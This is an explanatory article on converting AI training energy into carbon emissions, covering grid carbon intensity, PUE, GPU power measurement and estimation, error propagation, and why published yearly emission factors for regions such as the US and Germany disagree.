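# Converting Compute Energy into Carbon Emissions: Grid Carbon Intensity and the Errors of Yearly Regional Averages

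## How does energy use become a carbon figure?

The carbon footprint of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the greenhouse gas emitted in building and running it. Training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust a model's numerical parameters, makes up a large and fairly well-defined part of that footprint. Power stations emit the gas from training, often far from the data centre, and no instrument can measure how much of their emissions belongs to each customer. Researchers and companies therefore calculate a training run's emissions by multiplying the electricity it used by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity generated. They most often use a yearly average carbon intensity for a country or region. That average can differ considerably from the carbon intensity at the place and time of the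 run, so the published total depends on which one they use.

These errors matter more as data centres use more electricity. Their share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) quotes a forecast of between 6.7% and 12.7% by 2028, with AI responsible for more than half of that consumption.

### Power, energy and the grid

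Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A small electric heater draws about one kilowatt (kW) of power, so in an hour it uses about one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. A thousand kilowatt-hours make one megawatt-hour (MWh).

A grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and local wires that supplies electricity to its users. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so grid operators run many power stations at once, and a data centre draws on their combined output. The shares of coal, gas, nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power in that output make up the grid's mix. The mix determines the grid's carbon intensity, usually measured in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would have the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases emitted.

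The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes output and emissions for each fuel, which can be used to calculate the country's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. In 2023, according to EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, coal plants emitted 2.31 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour (about 1,050 g) and gas plants emitted 0.96 pounds (about 437 g). Coal supplied 16.1% of the country's electricity and gas 43.2%, so coal contributed 169 g to the average kilowatt-hour (0.161 × 1,050) and gas 189 g (0.432 × 437). Oil and a few minor sources added 8 g, which brings the national average to 366 g/kWh. Plants burning coal, gas or oil produced about 60% of the power and 99% of the CO2.

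The EIA counts wind, solar, hydro and biomass as carbon neutral, but this depends on which emissions are included. Building a wind farm or mining uranium emits greenhouse gas, and typical life-cycle estimates are about 12 g/kWh for wind and nuclear power and 40 to 50 g/kWh for solar panels. These emissions barely change the average carbon intensity of a grid that burns a lot of coal, but they make up most of it on a grid that burns almost no fossil fuel.

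### The formula

The standard calculation has three factors:

**emissions = energy of the computing equipment × PUE × carbon intensity**

The energy that computing equipment uses is its average power multiplied by the hours it runs. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The total includes cooling and the losses from converting and distributing power inside the building. With a PUE of 1.2, a site takes 1.2 kWh from the grid for every 1 kWh that reaches the computers. A site with no such overhead would have a PUE of 1.

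The third factor is the carbon intensity. A carbon intensity value published for use as a multiplier in this way is called an emission factor. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours and a kilogram is 1,000 grams, so a figure in g/kWh is the same number in kilograms per megawatt-hour (kg/MWh). For example, 400 g/kWh equals 400 kg/MWh, or 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

### The example run

A hypothetical training run shows the effect of each factor in tonnes. It uses 1,000 servers, each with eight accelerators, the chips that do the training arithmetic. Each server draws 8 kW on average, and the run lasts 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. The data centre has a PUE of 1.2, and the grid has a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh.

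- Power of the servers: 1,000 × 8 kW = 8,000 kW
- Energy of the servers: 8,000 kW × 1,250 h = 10,000,000 kWh = 10,000 MWh
- Energy at the data centre's meter: 10,000 MWh × 1.2 = 12,000 MWh
- Emissions: 12,000 MWh × 400 kg/MWh = 4,800,000 kg = 4,800 tonnes of CO2e

For scale, 12,000 MWh is about the yearly electricity use of 900 people in the United States, based on the national average per person, including industrial use.

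Because the calculation is a multiplication, a 10% error in any one factor causes a 10% error in the total. However, some factors can plausibly vary much more than others. Using a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.2 would lower the example run's total to 4,400 tonnes, and a PUE of 1.5 would raise it to 6,000. Carbon intensity has a much wider range. Each additional g/kWh adds 12 tonnes to the example run, and national averages differ by hundreds of g/kWh.

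### How much the grid changes the answer

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Free*, compare the average grid carbon intensity of 21 countries and areas in 2024, which ranges from 35 g/kWh in Switzerland to 705 g/kWh in India. With the same servers, hours and building, the example run emits 420 tonnes at the Swiss average and 8,460 tonnes at the Indian average.

The averages come from the energy think tank Ember, whose latest yearly survey, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), extends them to 2025. The last column below multiplies each average by the example run's 12,000 MWh.

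| Place | Carbon intensity in 2025 (g/kWh) | Main features of the mix | Example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 670 | coal 71% | 8,040 |
| China | 525 | coal 54%, wind and solar 22% | 6,300 |
| Japan | 477 | gas 33%, coal 32% | 5,724 |
| World | 458 | coal 33%, gas 22% | 5,496 |
| Russia | 450 | gas 45%, nuclear 18%, hydro 17% | 5,400 |
| United States | 384 | gas 40%, coal 16% | 4,608 |
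| European Union | 210 | wind and solar 30%, nuclear 23% | 2,520 |
| Brazil | 110 | hydro 52%, wind and solar 27% | 1,320 |

A country's place in this table depends on which fossil fuels it burns as well as their share of its electricity. Fossil fuels generated 57% of electricity in both the United States and the world, but the US average is 74 g/kWh lower because American plants burn more gas and less coal. For the example run, that difference amounts to 888 tonnes. Russia's fossil fuel share is higher, at 64%, but its average is slightly below the world's for the same reason.

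Longer lists of countries widen the range further. *2025 Electricity Emission Factors*, from the engineering company ABB, lists Norway at 5.5 g/kWh and South Africa at 872.6, which would put the example run at 66 tonnes or about 10,500. Sources can also disagree about the same country. ABB lists Switzerland at 21.3 g/kWh, more than a third below Ember's 35. The difference is only about 160 tonnes on the example run because the Swiss grid is so clean.

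The same effect appears in real training runs. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, list published estimates for two language models of similar size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 1,287 MWh to train and caused 552 tonnes of CO2e, assuming an average US grid. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear, took 433 MWh and caused 24.7 tonnes. Dividing emissions by energy gives about 429 g/kWh for GPT-3 and 57 g/kWh for BLOOM. BLOOM used a third of the electricity, but at GPT-3's carbon intensity it would still have emitted about 186 tonnes, more than seven times its estimated total. The grid therefore made a larger proportional difference than the lower energy use. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods, and Bahi and colleagues warn against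 comparing the rows directly. It is safer to rely on their more general claim that the same computing work can emit over ten times as much on a coal-heavy grid as on one that runs on hydro or nuclear power.

### What the figure leaves out, and who reports it

The formula covers only operational carbon, the emissions from the electricity that equipment uses. It leaves out embodied carbon, the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the equipment and the building. According to Kim and colleagues, many studies find that operational carbon is the larger part for AI systems, but this also depends on the grid. Moving the example run from a 400 g/kWh grid to the Swiss one would cut its operational carbon by 91% and leave the embodied carbon of the 1,000 servers unchanged. The errors of yearly regional averages directly affect operational carbon, while embodied carbon has its own data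 problems.

Companies that publish their emissions usually follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from facilities and equipment the company owns or controls, such as a diesel generator at a data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, including the manufacture of its servers.

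A training run's emissions fall under scope 2 or scope 3 of the developer's accounts, depending on who owns the data centre. If a company trains the model in its own data centre on electricity from the grid, the 4,800 tonnes of the example run belong in its scope 2. If it rents the same servers from a cloud provider, the emissions belong in its scope 3, and the provider reports them in scope 2. An AI developer's scope 2 figures may therefore leave out most of its training emissions.

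### The choices inside the last factor

Converting the 12,000 MWh into emissions means multiplying it by a carbon intensity. The local grid has no single intensity, because the figure depends on several choices.

One is the region that the average covers. For a data centre in Texas, the analyst could use the average for the United States, for the state or for the part of the grid that serves the site. EIA publishes a factor for every state. Ember's national averages count electricity generated inside a country and exclude imports, according to Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid*, an entry in a commercial database of emission factors. The 420 tonnes for Switzerland are therefore based on Swiss generation alone, although a data centre there may run partly on imported power.

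The averaging period also matters, because a 1,250-hour run takes up about 14% of a year and a yearly average includes all the other hours too. Carbon intensity varies within the day, and in the four grids that Zhang and colleagues followed through 2025, the highest values were 2.7 to 5.9 times the lowest. It also changes from year to year. India's average fell from 705 g/kWh in 2024 to 670 in 2025, mostly because solar, wind and hydro output grew faster than demand. Using one year's average instead of the other changes the example run's estimated emissions by 420 tonnes, as much as the entire run would emit at the Swiss average.

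Carbon intensity also depends on which power stations are counted. Average intensity spreads the emissions of all the plants on a grid over all its users. Marginal intensity counts only the emissions that one extra unit of demand causes, which come from whichever plants raise their output to meet it. The average may suit someone who wants to share out existing emissions fairly, while the marginal figure may suit someone who wants to know what would have happened without the training run.

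The last choice is whether to base the figure on the physical grid or on the contracts a company has signed. Many data centre operators pay for wind or solar power generated elsewhere, and accounting rules allow them to publish a market-based figure, which reflects those purchases, alongside a location-based figure, which reflects the grid at the site. For the example run, the market-based figure could be zero while the location-based figure stays at 4,800 tonnes.

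## How is the energy of a training run measured or modelled?

The example run's 12,000 MWh is based on an average of 8 kW per server, 1,250 hours and a PUE of 1.2. The company running the servers can meter their power. Few developers publish power data, so outsiders usually estimate it from hardware specifications. Both metering and estimation can introduce errors.

### Where the meter sits

A data centre can meter electricity at several points on its way to the chips.

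| Level | Instrument | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | sensor on the accelerator's circuit board | the accelerators | processors, memory, fans, network, building |
| Server | management controller inside the server | everything in the server, including its fans | network switches, shared storage, building |
| Rack | power distribution unit that feeds the rack's sockets | all equipment plugged into the rack | equipment in other racks, building |
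| Building | meters on the incoming power lines | the whole site | how much each job used |

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers often rely on the sensors built into Nvidia's GPUs because the software that reads them comes with the driver. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked these sensors on more than 70 GPUs, partly against an external power meter. They found an error of about ±5%, rather than the ±5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. On Nvidia's A100 and H100, two chips common in AI training, the sensor sampled power during only 25% of the running time. Much of the resulting error averages out over a long run, unless the power rises and falls in step with the sampling.

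The equipment the GPU sensor doesn't cover matters more. Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026), in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, metered a research data centre in Trieste for 28 days, from single chips up to the building. In one test, a server with eight H100s ran language models to answer users' requests. Total energy, including the building's overhead, was 2.4 to 4.6 times what the working GPUs used. The ratio was highest when only two of the eight GPUs were working. Training normally uses all eight, so the lower end of the range is the better guide.

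The research organisation Epoch AI calculated a similar ratio from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and the building multiplies it by 1.4 at peak load, for a total of 2.44 times the GPU power. Researchers often use such ratios where meter readings are missing. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured GPU power while developing the Olmo 3 language models, then multiplied it by 1.74 (Epoch AI's 1.53 × 1.14) and by a PUE of 1.2, so their energy figure is based partly on measurements and partly on specifications.

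A meter also has to sample often enough to give an accurate average. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded processor and GPU power every tenth of a second. When 16 servers trained an image generator, their combined draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW, so an average based on a few readings could have been far off.

### Estimating energy from specifications

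Without meter readings, the usual estimate is:

**energy = accelerator-hours × rated power × utilisation × PUE**

Rated power is the maximum draw the manufacturer specifies, and utilisation scales it down to the average draw. Many estimates leave out utilisation, which effectively assumes it is 100%. The result then depends on whether the analyst uses the rating of the chip or of the whole server.

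The example run uses 8,000 accelerators for 1,250 hours, or 10 million accelerator-hours. If they are H100s, each has a rating of 700 W, which gives 7,000 MWh, or 8,400 MWh with the PUE. At 400 g/kWh that is 3,360 tonnes, 30% below the 4,800 tonnes from measured power, because the chip rating ignores the rest of the server. The rating for a whole server with eight H100s is 10.2 kW:

- Energy of the servers: 1,000 × 10.2 kW × 1,250 h = 12,750 MWh
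- Energy at the meter: 12,750 MWh × 1.2 = 15,300 MWh
- Emissions: 15,300 MWh × 400 kg/MWh = 6,120 tonnes

This estimate is 27.5% too high. Data centre designers use the rating to size cables and power supplies, so it has to cover more than a server normally draws. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one of these servers through its rack at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. It drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model. Even in a stress test that fully loaded the GPUs and processors, it drew a median of 8.43 kW.

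Adding a utilisation figure to the formula helps only if it is average power as a share of rated power, but monitoring software usually reports the share of time that the GPUs are busy. In the Brookhaven language-model run the GPUs were busy 93% of the time, and 93% of the rated 10.2 kW is 9.5 kW, a fifth above the real draw. In an image-classification run they were busy 36% of the time, which gives 3.7 kW, but the server drew 4.68 kW. A server uses power even when idle, so its draw does not fall in proportion to its work.

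Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, allow for this by assuming that AI servers draw 20% of rated power when idle and run at 80% utilisation during training. If power rises linearly from idle to full load, a 10.2 kW server would average about 8.6 kW. The estimate for the example run would then be roughly 5,140 tonnes, which is 7% too high.

Sometimes the accelerator-hours are also unknown, and the analyst has only an estimate of the total arithmetic that the training needed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert arithmetic into hours to estimate training costs:

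**accelerator-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)**

Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu put it between 15% and 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections. If the example run took 10 million hours at 35% utilisation, the same arithmetic at 15% would take 23.3 million hours. With the same power per server, the estimate would rise from 4,800 tonnes to 11,200. Chips that spend more time waiting draw less power, so the real range would be narrower, but an estimate based on utilisation is still much less certain than one that starts from known hours.

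### A power model fitted to measurements

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, tried to replace the rating with an estimate closer to real use. They combined the Brookhaven readings with power logs that a cloud company had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The combined data had 116,646 readings from nine jobs that trained language models and image classifiers on 1 to 64 servers. Each server had eight H100s and a 10.2 kW rating.

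The highest average power for any job was 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating, slightly below the example run's 8 kW. A 64-server job averaged 7.67 kW, so power per server did not rise with the number of servers. Newkirk and colleagues caution that commercial runs, which use tens of thousands of chips, may behave differently.

They then fitted an equation for a server's average power:

**power = 1.86 kW + B × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))**

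The idle draw is 1.86 kW, and x is the number of arithmetic operations each server performs in one training step. B is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image models. Power rises with the work per step, but more and more slowly. The model's energy estimates differed from the measured values by about 11% on average, compared with 27% for estimates based on the chip rating and 37% for those based on the server rating. The average error was 5.4% on four jobs that were not used to fit the model.

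Newkirk and colleagues estimated the energy used in a hypothetical 90-day run training one model on 2,500 such servers in Iowa. Their model predicts 7.3 kW per server and about 49 GWh for the run (1 GWh is 1,000 MWh), while the 10.2 kW rating gives 68 GWh. At the regional carbon intensity of 428 kg/MWh, the 19 GWh difference corresponds to about 8,132 tonnes, or 1.7 times the emissions of the entire example run. Both totals include a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for power conversion losses. PUE normally covers those losses already, so both may be about a tenth too high, but this barely affects their ratio.

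### What counts as part of the run

Before the run that produces the released model, developers use a lot of compute on comparisons of settings, small versions of the model and failed runs. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that this development work took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy. Development caused 2,757 tonnes of CO2e and the final runs caused 647. Generating artificial training data on another supercomputer added 675 tonnes. If the example run were the final run of a project with the same split between development and final training, the two together would have emitted about 25,000 tonnes.

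This share is probably not unique to one project. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, 12.3% of the Chinese company Z.ai's, and 22.6% of MiniMax's, also a Chinese company. Their shares of energy may differ, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The estimate for development depends on whether a published percentage is relative to training or to total computing. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study with Morrison as lead author, put the impact of development at about 50% of that of training, which would add 2,400 tonnes to the example run. Morrison and colleagues later described the result as about 50% of total computing, which would add 4,800 tonnes.

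Training jobs also use energy while idle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that over 31 days on an academic cluster, training jobs spent 13% of their time and used 6% of their energy with a program loaded on the GPU but no work running. A server meter includes this energy, but an estimate from the number of operations can easily miss it. Servers may also sit reserved before or after a job. If the example run's 1,000 servers idled at 1.86 kW each for 100 hours while engineers fixed a fault, they would add about 89 tonnes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that Google counted idle machines when it measured the energy of answering text prompts, but excluded networking inside the data centre as negligible for a prompt. Networking may not be negligible for training, in which thousands of accelerators exchange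 results throughout the run. Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the servers would add 672 tonnes to the example run.

The energy attributed to a training run depends on how the power of shared equipment is divided among jobs, as well as on which equipment is counted. In Trieste, 23 storage servers drew about 9.2 kW when idle and 9.65 kW during a heavy test. Counting only the extra power a job causes gives 0.45 kW, while counting the whole system's power while the job runs gives more than 20 times as much.

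### Why PUE is also an average

A published PUE is usually a yearly average, but the ratio changes with the weather because cooling takes more power on hot days. Pasianotto and colleagues recorded values between 1.25 and 1.60 within their 28 days. With the same servers and hours, the example run would cause 5,000 tonnes of emissions at the lower value and 6,400 at the higher. This was a small research site, and a 52-day run would average out some of the variation, but a summer run can still have a higher PUE than the yearly figure.

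Some published values are not yearly figures. Epoch AI's 1.4 is the ratio at full load, which is useful for sizing a grid connection, but using it in place of the example run's 1.2 would overstate the run's energy by about 17%.

PUE also depends on which equipment counts as computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues point out that an H100 server's own meter includes its internal fans, so their power counts as computing power. If a server draws 8 kW, including 0.8 kW for its fans, and the building adds 1.6 kW, the PUE is 1.2. If the building's cooling system replaced the fans and used the same 0.8 kW, the total would stay at 9.6 kW but the PUE would rise to 1.33. Multiplying one design's server power by the other design's PUE would therefore give the wrong total.

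### How the errors combine

When the relative errors of several factors are independent, the relative error of their product is approximately the square root of the sum of their squares:

**total error = √(error₁² + error₂² + …)**

If the energy of the example run is uncertain by 20% and the carbon intensity by 15%, the total emissions are uncertain by √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, or 25%, which is 1,200 tonnes either way. This is less than the 35% from adding the two errors, because an overestimate of one factor will sometimes be offset by an underestimate of the other. Most of the total error comes from the larger of the two, so cutting the error in carbon intensity from 15% to 5% would only reduce the total error to about 21%.

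The rule assumes that each error is as likely to be too high as too low, but a bias is always in the same direction. Rated server power, for example, was too high in every job that Newkirk and colleagues studied. Suppose an analyst multiplies the 10.2 kW rating, which is 27.5% too high, by the peak PUE of 1.4, which is 16.7% too high. The rule gives a combined error of 32% in either direction, but the two errors compound, so the resulting estimate of 7,140 tonnes is 49% too high.

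Averaging more measurements reduces random error but does not remove a bias. If 8,000 GPU sensors each had a random error of 5%, their average would be off by less than 0.1%, but if all of them read 5% low, the average would also be 5% low. Denain and Wu allow for this in their simulations by drawing one utilisation value at a time and applying it to every model. Drawing a separate value for each model would let errors that may be common to all the models cancel out.

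Smith and colleagues' central estimate of US data centre electricity use in 2030 is 649 TWh (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). Changing one assumption at a time gives a range of 578 to 782 TWh. Pushing every assumption in the same direction widens the range to 521 to 843 TWh, but they consider that combination unlikely and present it as a stress test.

An analyst who knows the size of a bias can correct for it. Multiplying the 15,300 MWh from rated power by 76% gives about 11,630 MWh, or 4,650 tonnes, which is 3% below the figure from measured power. Some error remains because jobs differ, but it can go in either direction, so the square-root rule describes it better.

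## How is a yearly regional average made, and why do published ones disagree?

To convert a training run's energy use into emissions, an analyst usually takes the region's carbon intensity from a published table. This figure is a yearly average, calculated by dividing a year's emissions from the region's power plants by the electricity they produced that year. Both totals are partly estimates, and publishers differ on which emissions and which electricity to include. Official factors for Germany in 2020 differ by almost a third, so estimates for the example run range from about 3,550 to 5,180 tonnes.

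### From power plant to regional average

The most widely used factors for the United States come from the Emissions & Generation Resource Integrated Database (eGRID) of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *eGRID2023 Technical Guide* (2025) explains how the agency compiled the edition for 2023, which lists about 12,600 power plants.

EPA starts with individual generating units, such as a boiler or a turbine. Most of the CO2 in the database comes from units that already report to EPA under air pollution rules, generally fossil fuel units of more than 25 megawatts that sell electricity. Their operators monitor the gas flowing up the stack or meter the fuel going in.

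For all other units, EPA estimates the CO2 from fuel records. The EIA surveys plants on the fuel they burn and the electricity they generate, and EPA multiplies the heat content of the fuel by a standard factor for each fuel type. Some plants report fuel only for a group of similar machines, so EPA divides that fuel among the machines by rated capacity. EPA counts nuclear, wind, solar and hydro units as emitting zero CO2.

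Some records cover only part of the year. In the 2023 data, 181 units had reported to EPA only for May to September, when limits on smog-forming gases apply. EPA filled in the other seven months from the EIA surveys for 124 of them. It could not match the two sets of records for the remaining 57, so their yearly totals still cover only five months.

EPA then makes two deductions. It subtracts the CO2 from burning biomass, such as wood or landfill gas, on the assumption that trees and crops absorbed the same amount while they grew. It then removes part of the emissions of combined heat and power (CHP) plants, which supply heat or steam as well as electricity. In EPA's worked example, the deductions reduce the CO2 counted towards the electricity of a plant that mainly burns biogas from 75,817 US tons to 2,094.

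For CHP plants, EPA calculates the share of emissions that belongs to electricity as follows:

**electricity share = electricity ÷ (electricity + 0.75 × useful heat)**

Suppose a plant burns gas containing 500,000 MWh of heat, and produces 150,000 MWh of electricity and 160,000 MWh of useful heat. Gas emits about 180 kg of CO2 per MWh of heat, so the plant emits about 90,000 tonnes. If useful heat is weighted at 75%, it counts as 120,000 MWh. Electricity's share is then 150,000 ÷ (150,000 + 120,000), or 56%, which is about 50,000 tonnes of the plant's emissions.

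Finally, EPA divides the remaining emissions by net generation, which is the electricity a plant sends to the grid after running its own pumps and fans. For a region, it divides the total emissions of all the plants by their total net generation. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical region with three plants.

| Plant | Emissions (tonnes) | Net generation (MWh) | Intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
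| Coal plant | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Gas plant that also sells heat | 50,000 | 150,000 | 333 |
| Wind farm | 0 | 850,000 | 0 |
| Whole region | 1,050,000 | 2,000,000 | 525 |

A plain average of the three intensities would be 444 g/kWh, which is too low because it gives the coal plant only a third of the weight, although the plant generates half of the electricity.

Errors in net generation, the denominator of the average, also affect the result. A standby plant can use more electricity in a year than it produces, which makes its net generation negative. EPA first counted such plants as zero in the 2023 edition, then corrected them in a later revision, which changed some emission rates, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of eGRID*. Negative values matter most where total generation is small. EPA's *Known Issues, Data Notes, and Revisions* describes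 a large grid region where the average emission rate for oil plants was extremely high because two plants with negative generation shrank the total. The average over all fuels is much less sensitive because its denominator is far larger.

An eGRID factor describes electricity as it leaves the power plant. It excludes imports from other regions, emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, and losses in the power lines. EPA estimates the losses at 4.2% of the electricity supplied and advises dividing consumption by 1 − 0.042 to include them. The example run's 12,000 MWh would then require about 12,530 MWh of generation, which adds about 210 tonnes at 400 g/kWh.

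### Other publishers of yearly factors

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes factors for most countries, which it calculates from national statistics on fuel use and generation. Many governments also publish their own. The UK government, for example, issues a new set each year for company reporting, with separate values for generation, grid losses and fuel supply, and companies add up the ones they need.

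Ember, the source of the national averages in the first section's table, multiplies each country's generation from each fuel by an emission factor for that fuel. Its factors cover the full life cycle, including methane leaks from coal mines and gas wells and the construction of power plants, while the eGRID factors cover only emissions at the plants.

The US averages reflect this difference in coverage. Cornerstone's *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026) updates a set of EPA tables with eGRID data for 2024, and Climatiq lists the national average in those data as 341 g/kWh. Ember's average for 2025 is 43 g/kWh higher, which adds about 520 tonnes to the example run. The difference in years probably explains little of the gap, because multiplying Ember's 2025 shares of coal and gas by the EIA's emissions per kilowatt-hour for each fuel gives about 343 g/kWh, close to the eGRID figure. Most of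 the remaining difference probably comes from the life-cycle emissions that Ember includes.

### Official factors for Germany

*Towards Standardized Grid Emission Factors* (Schäfer, Cerdas and Herrmann, 2023) makes the most detailed comparison of such choices. It starts with the values that official bodies published for Germany in 2020. The German environment agency, UBA, publishes four, which range from 369 to 432 g/kWh depending on what they include. The IEA's factor was the lowest, 31.5% below the highest, or about 296 g/kWh.

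| Factor for Germany in 2020 | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | about 296 | 3,552 |
| UBA, CO2 from power plants only | 369 | 4,428 |
| UBA, life-cycle CO2e | 432 | 5,184 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1,632 tonnes, about a third of the original 4,800-tonne estimate. The run uses the same electricity in all three cases, so a company could report a large cut in emissions just by switching from UBA's highest factor to the IEA's.

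To find out where the differences came from, Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 48 earlier studies and identified nine choices that affect a factor. They then calculated Germany's carbon intensity for every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2022. They took emissions per unit of fuel from UBA and electricity data from the European Union's statistics office and the association of European grid operators. Running the calculation with every combination of options gave 2,304 versions of the factor. For 2020, the yearly averages of these versions ranged from about 200 to 600 g/kWh, with a mean of 337.

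That range overstates the disagreement a user is likely to meet, because some options are deliberately extreme. For example, one assigns all the emissions of CHP plants to heat, which makes their electricity appear carbon-free. The official values, which range from 296 to 432, are a better guide.

Schäfer and colleagues also tried to reproduce the official values using each publisher's choices. They came within 1.2% of the IEA's factor and 4.5% of the European Environment Agency's, but their results differed from UBA's by 11.8% to 20.8%. UBA works from national totals for emissions and energy, while Schäfer and colleagues added up the output of each type of plant. The two calculations also treat imports differently and use different estimates of how strongly each greenhouse gas warms the climate. Published averages can therefore differ by more than 10% even when their methods appear to be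 the same.

### The effect of each choice

Schäfer and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by averaging all the versions of the factor that used one option and comparing the result with the average of all those that used another. The table lists the effects they found for Germany across the four years, and its last column applies each one separately to the example run's 4,800 tonnes. Later sections cover imports and hourly data, which concern where and when the electricity is used.

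| Change in method | Effect on the factor | Effect on the example run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Count CO2e over 100 years instead of CO2 only | +5.0% to +5.9% | +240 to +283 |
| Count CO2e over 20 years instead of CO2 only | +12.4% to +14.8% | +595 to +710 |
| Include life-cycle emissions as well as those from operating the plants | +13.8% to +16.7% | +662 to +802 |
| Assign all CHP emissions to electricity instead of sharing them by energy content | +10.7% to +12.7% | +514 to +610 |
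| Include plants that generate only for their owner's use | −0.2% to −0.8% | −10 to −38 |
| Divide by net instead of gross generation | +3.5% to +4.1% | +168 to +197 |
| Include losses in pumped storage | +0.4% to +0.6% | +19 to +29 |
| Include losses in the grid | +5.4% to +5.6% | +259 to +269 |

**Life-cycle emissions.** A combustion factor counts emissions from the power plant's stack. A life-cycle factor adds the emissions from mining, drilling and transporting fuel, and often those from building the plant. The earlier studies that Schäfer and colleagues reviewed put the increase for Germany at 2.2% to 13.2%, below the team's own result of 13.8% to 16.7%. The results differ partly because some studies count only the fuel supply, while others also count construction or disposal of the plant.

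**CO2 or CO2e.** Power plants also emit small amounts of methane and nitrous oxide. To convert them to CO2e, a publisher multiplies the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is its warming effect relative to the same mass of CO2 over a chosen period, usually 100 years. Methane's potential is about 28 over 100 years and 81 over 20 years, because it traps a lot of heat but stays in the air for only about a decade.

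Methane and nitrous oxide add little to the emissions from the plant itself. In EPA's *Summary Data* (2025), the factor for south and central Alaska is 899.0 pounds per MWh for CO2 and 904.5 for CO2e, or about 408 and 410 g/kWh, a difference of 30 tonnes on the example run. Updates to the two gases' warming potentials therefore have little effect on combustion factors. In the 2023 edition, EPA raised methane's from 25 to 28 and lowered nitrous oxide's from 298 to 265.

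Methane matters much more in a life-cycle factor than in a combustion factor, because most of it escapes before the fuel reaches the plant. In figures for Germany in 2017 that Schäfer and colleagues collected, the combustion factor was 439 g/kWh for CO2 alone. Counting CO2e instead added 9 g, including the life cycle added 40 g, and doing both added 68 g, which is 19 g more than the sum of the two separate increases. The extra 19 g is mostly methane from the fuel supply, which only appears in a factor that covers both the life cycle and the other gases. Adding up the percentages in the table would miss effects like this.

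**Combined heat and power.** A CHP plant burns one supply of fuel to make both electricity and heat. No physical measurement divides the emissions between them, so publishers use different rules. The table applies six of these rules to the hypothetical gas plant above, which emits 90,000 tonnes while producing 150,000 MWh of electricity and 160,000 MWh of heat.

| Rule | How it treats the heat | Intensity of the electricity (g/kWh) |
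|---|---|---|
| All to electricity | ignores it | 600 |
| Exergy | 1 MWh of heat counts as 0.22 MWh of electricity | 485 |
| UBA | 1 MWh of heat counts as 0.5 MWh of electricity | 391 |
| IEA | subtracts what a boiler with 90% efficiency would emit to make the heat | 387 |
| eGRID | 1 MWh of heat counts as 0.75 MWh of electricity | 333 |
| Energy content | 1 MWh of heat counts as 1 MWh of electricity | 290 |

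Exergy is the useful work an energy supply could do. Electricity can in principle be turned entirely into work, but heat at 90°C can yield only about 22% of its energy as work when the surroundings are at 9°C. The exergy rule therefore assigns most of the emissions to electricity, while the energy rule counts a unit of heat the same as a unit of electricity.

The choice of rule matters more in countries that get more of their power from CHP plants. In 2008, Denmark generated 81% of its electricity this way. Its factor was 351 g/kWh when emissions were split between heat and electricity by energy content, and 663 g/kWh when they were all assigned to electricity. The example run would emit 4,212 tonnes under the first rule and 7,956 tonnes under the second. In Germany, where the CHP share was 13%, the factor rose only from 547 to 601 g/kWh, and in Mexico, where the share was close to zero,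 it did not change.

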